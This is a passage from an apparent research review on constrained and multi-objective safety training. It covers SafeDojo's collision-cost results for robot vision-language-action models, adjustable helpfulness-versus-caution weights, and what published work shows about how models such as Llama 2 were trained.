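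*SafeDojo* (2026) applies the same separate standardisation to vision-language-action models, which receive camera images and an instruction and output robot movements. To avoid real collisions, the policy trains inside a world model, a network that predicts the video that would follow each movement. A classifier uses the predicted frames to estimate whether the task is succeeding, and another network predicts the probability of contact with an obstacle at each step. The cost of an attempt is the average of its 16 highest contact probabilities, so a long safe stretch does not offset a short dangerous one.

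On simulated tasks with obstacles near the target object, SafeDojo completed 53.25% of attempts without a collision, compared with 45.00% for SafeVLA, an existing constrained method. With obstacles along the robot's path, which neither method had trained on, the two were effectively tied at 49.62% for SafeDojo and 49.50% for SafeVLA. On five tasks with real robot arms, SafeDojo completed 70% of attempts safely, the highest rate of the methods tested, but there were few trials.

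In a closer test on one simulated task, the contact predictor improved safe completion more than the learned multiplier did. Without the predictor, safe completion fell from 48% to 38%. With the predictor but a fixed multiplier, it fell only to 46%, while completion with or without collisions rose from 60% to 68%. The multiplier's starting value mattered far more, with safe completion at 38% for a value of 0.1, 58% for 0.2 and 26% for 0.6. Training lasted at most 100 updates, too few for the multiplier to adjust from a bad starting value, so the designer still had to tune that value.

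The average predicted cost was 0.101, well within the budget of 0.2. Both the video and the contact probabilities are predictions, so this average does not show that the real collision limit holds. In the simulated tasks with nearby obstacles, about one in six completed attempts still involved a collision.

### A range of trade-offs

Multi-objective training can let the balance between helpfulness and caution be chosen after training. The seven fixed-weight models that Dai and colleagues trained form a coarse range from very helpful to very cautious. Varying λ in LARA's formula when the model answers can produce a similar range from one unchanged model. A pharmacist and a children's tutoring service could then use different settings.

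A menu shows what is lost in each trade-off, but it does not rule out dangerous settings. If users could choose λ, someone seeking instructions for a weapon would set it to zero. Developers could let users choose length or tone but keep the same limit on harm for everyone, as the delivery firm can change how much it values battery power while keeping its collision limit fixed.

Much multi-objective work on language models produces a single compromise between objectives. Girgis and colleagues describe a system that scores politeness, meaningfulness, actionability and safety and adds the four scores with equal weights, so politeness counts as much as safety. GDPO can reward some objectives only after others reach a minimum score. This resembles a thresholded lexicographic ordering and would let a developer withhold the reward for helpfulness until an answer is safe enough.

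### Use in deployed models

Published research gives only a partial picture of what developers do. Dai and colleagues cite technical reports from OpenAI and Anthropic as evidence that both companies used, during RLHF, prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. This shows that safety was part of training, but not whether the companies treated it as a constraint. Girgis and colleagues say that fixed, hand-set weights are common practice in fine-tuning large models. They also note that Constitutional AI, which Anthropic published in 2022, in practice reduces helpfulness and harmlessness to a single reward.

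Meta's Llama 2, released in 2023, was trained with separate reward models for helpfulness and safety, but accounts of how it used their scores are inconsistent. Dai and colleagues say its approach required adjusting the weights by hand. In the HC-RLHF paper, Chittepu and colleagues say in one place that it combined the two scores and in another that it used the safety model as a constraint. A rule that used the safety score only when that score fell below a threshold would fit both of these descriptions.

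This evidence does not show whether the developers of today's leading models use cost limits with learned multipliers. The experiments with Safe RLHF and its successors used language models with at most 8 billion parameters, so they also do not show whether such limits would work at the scale of the leading models.
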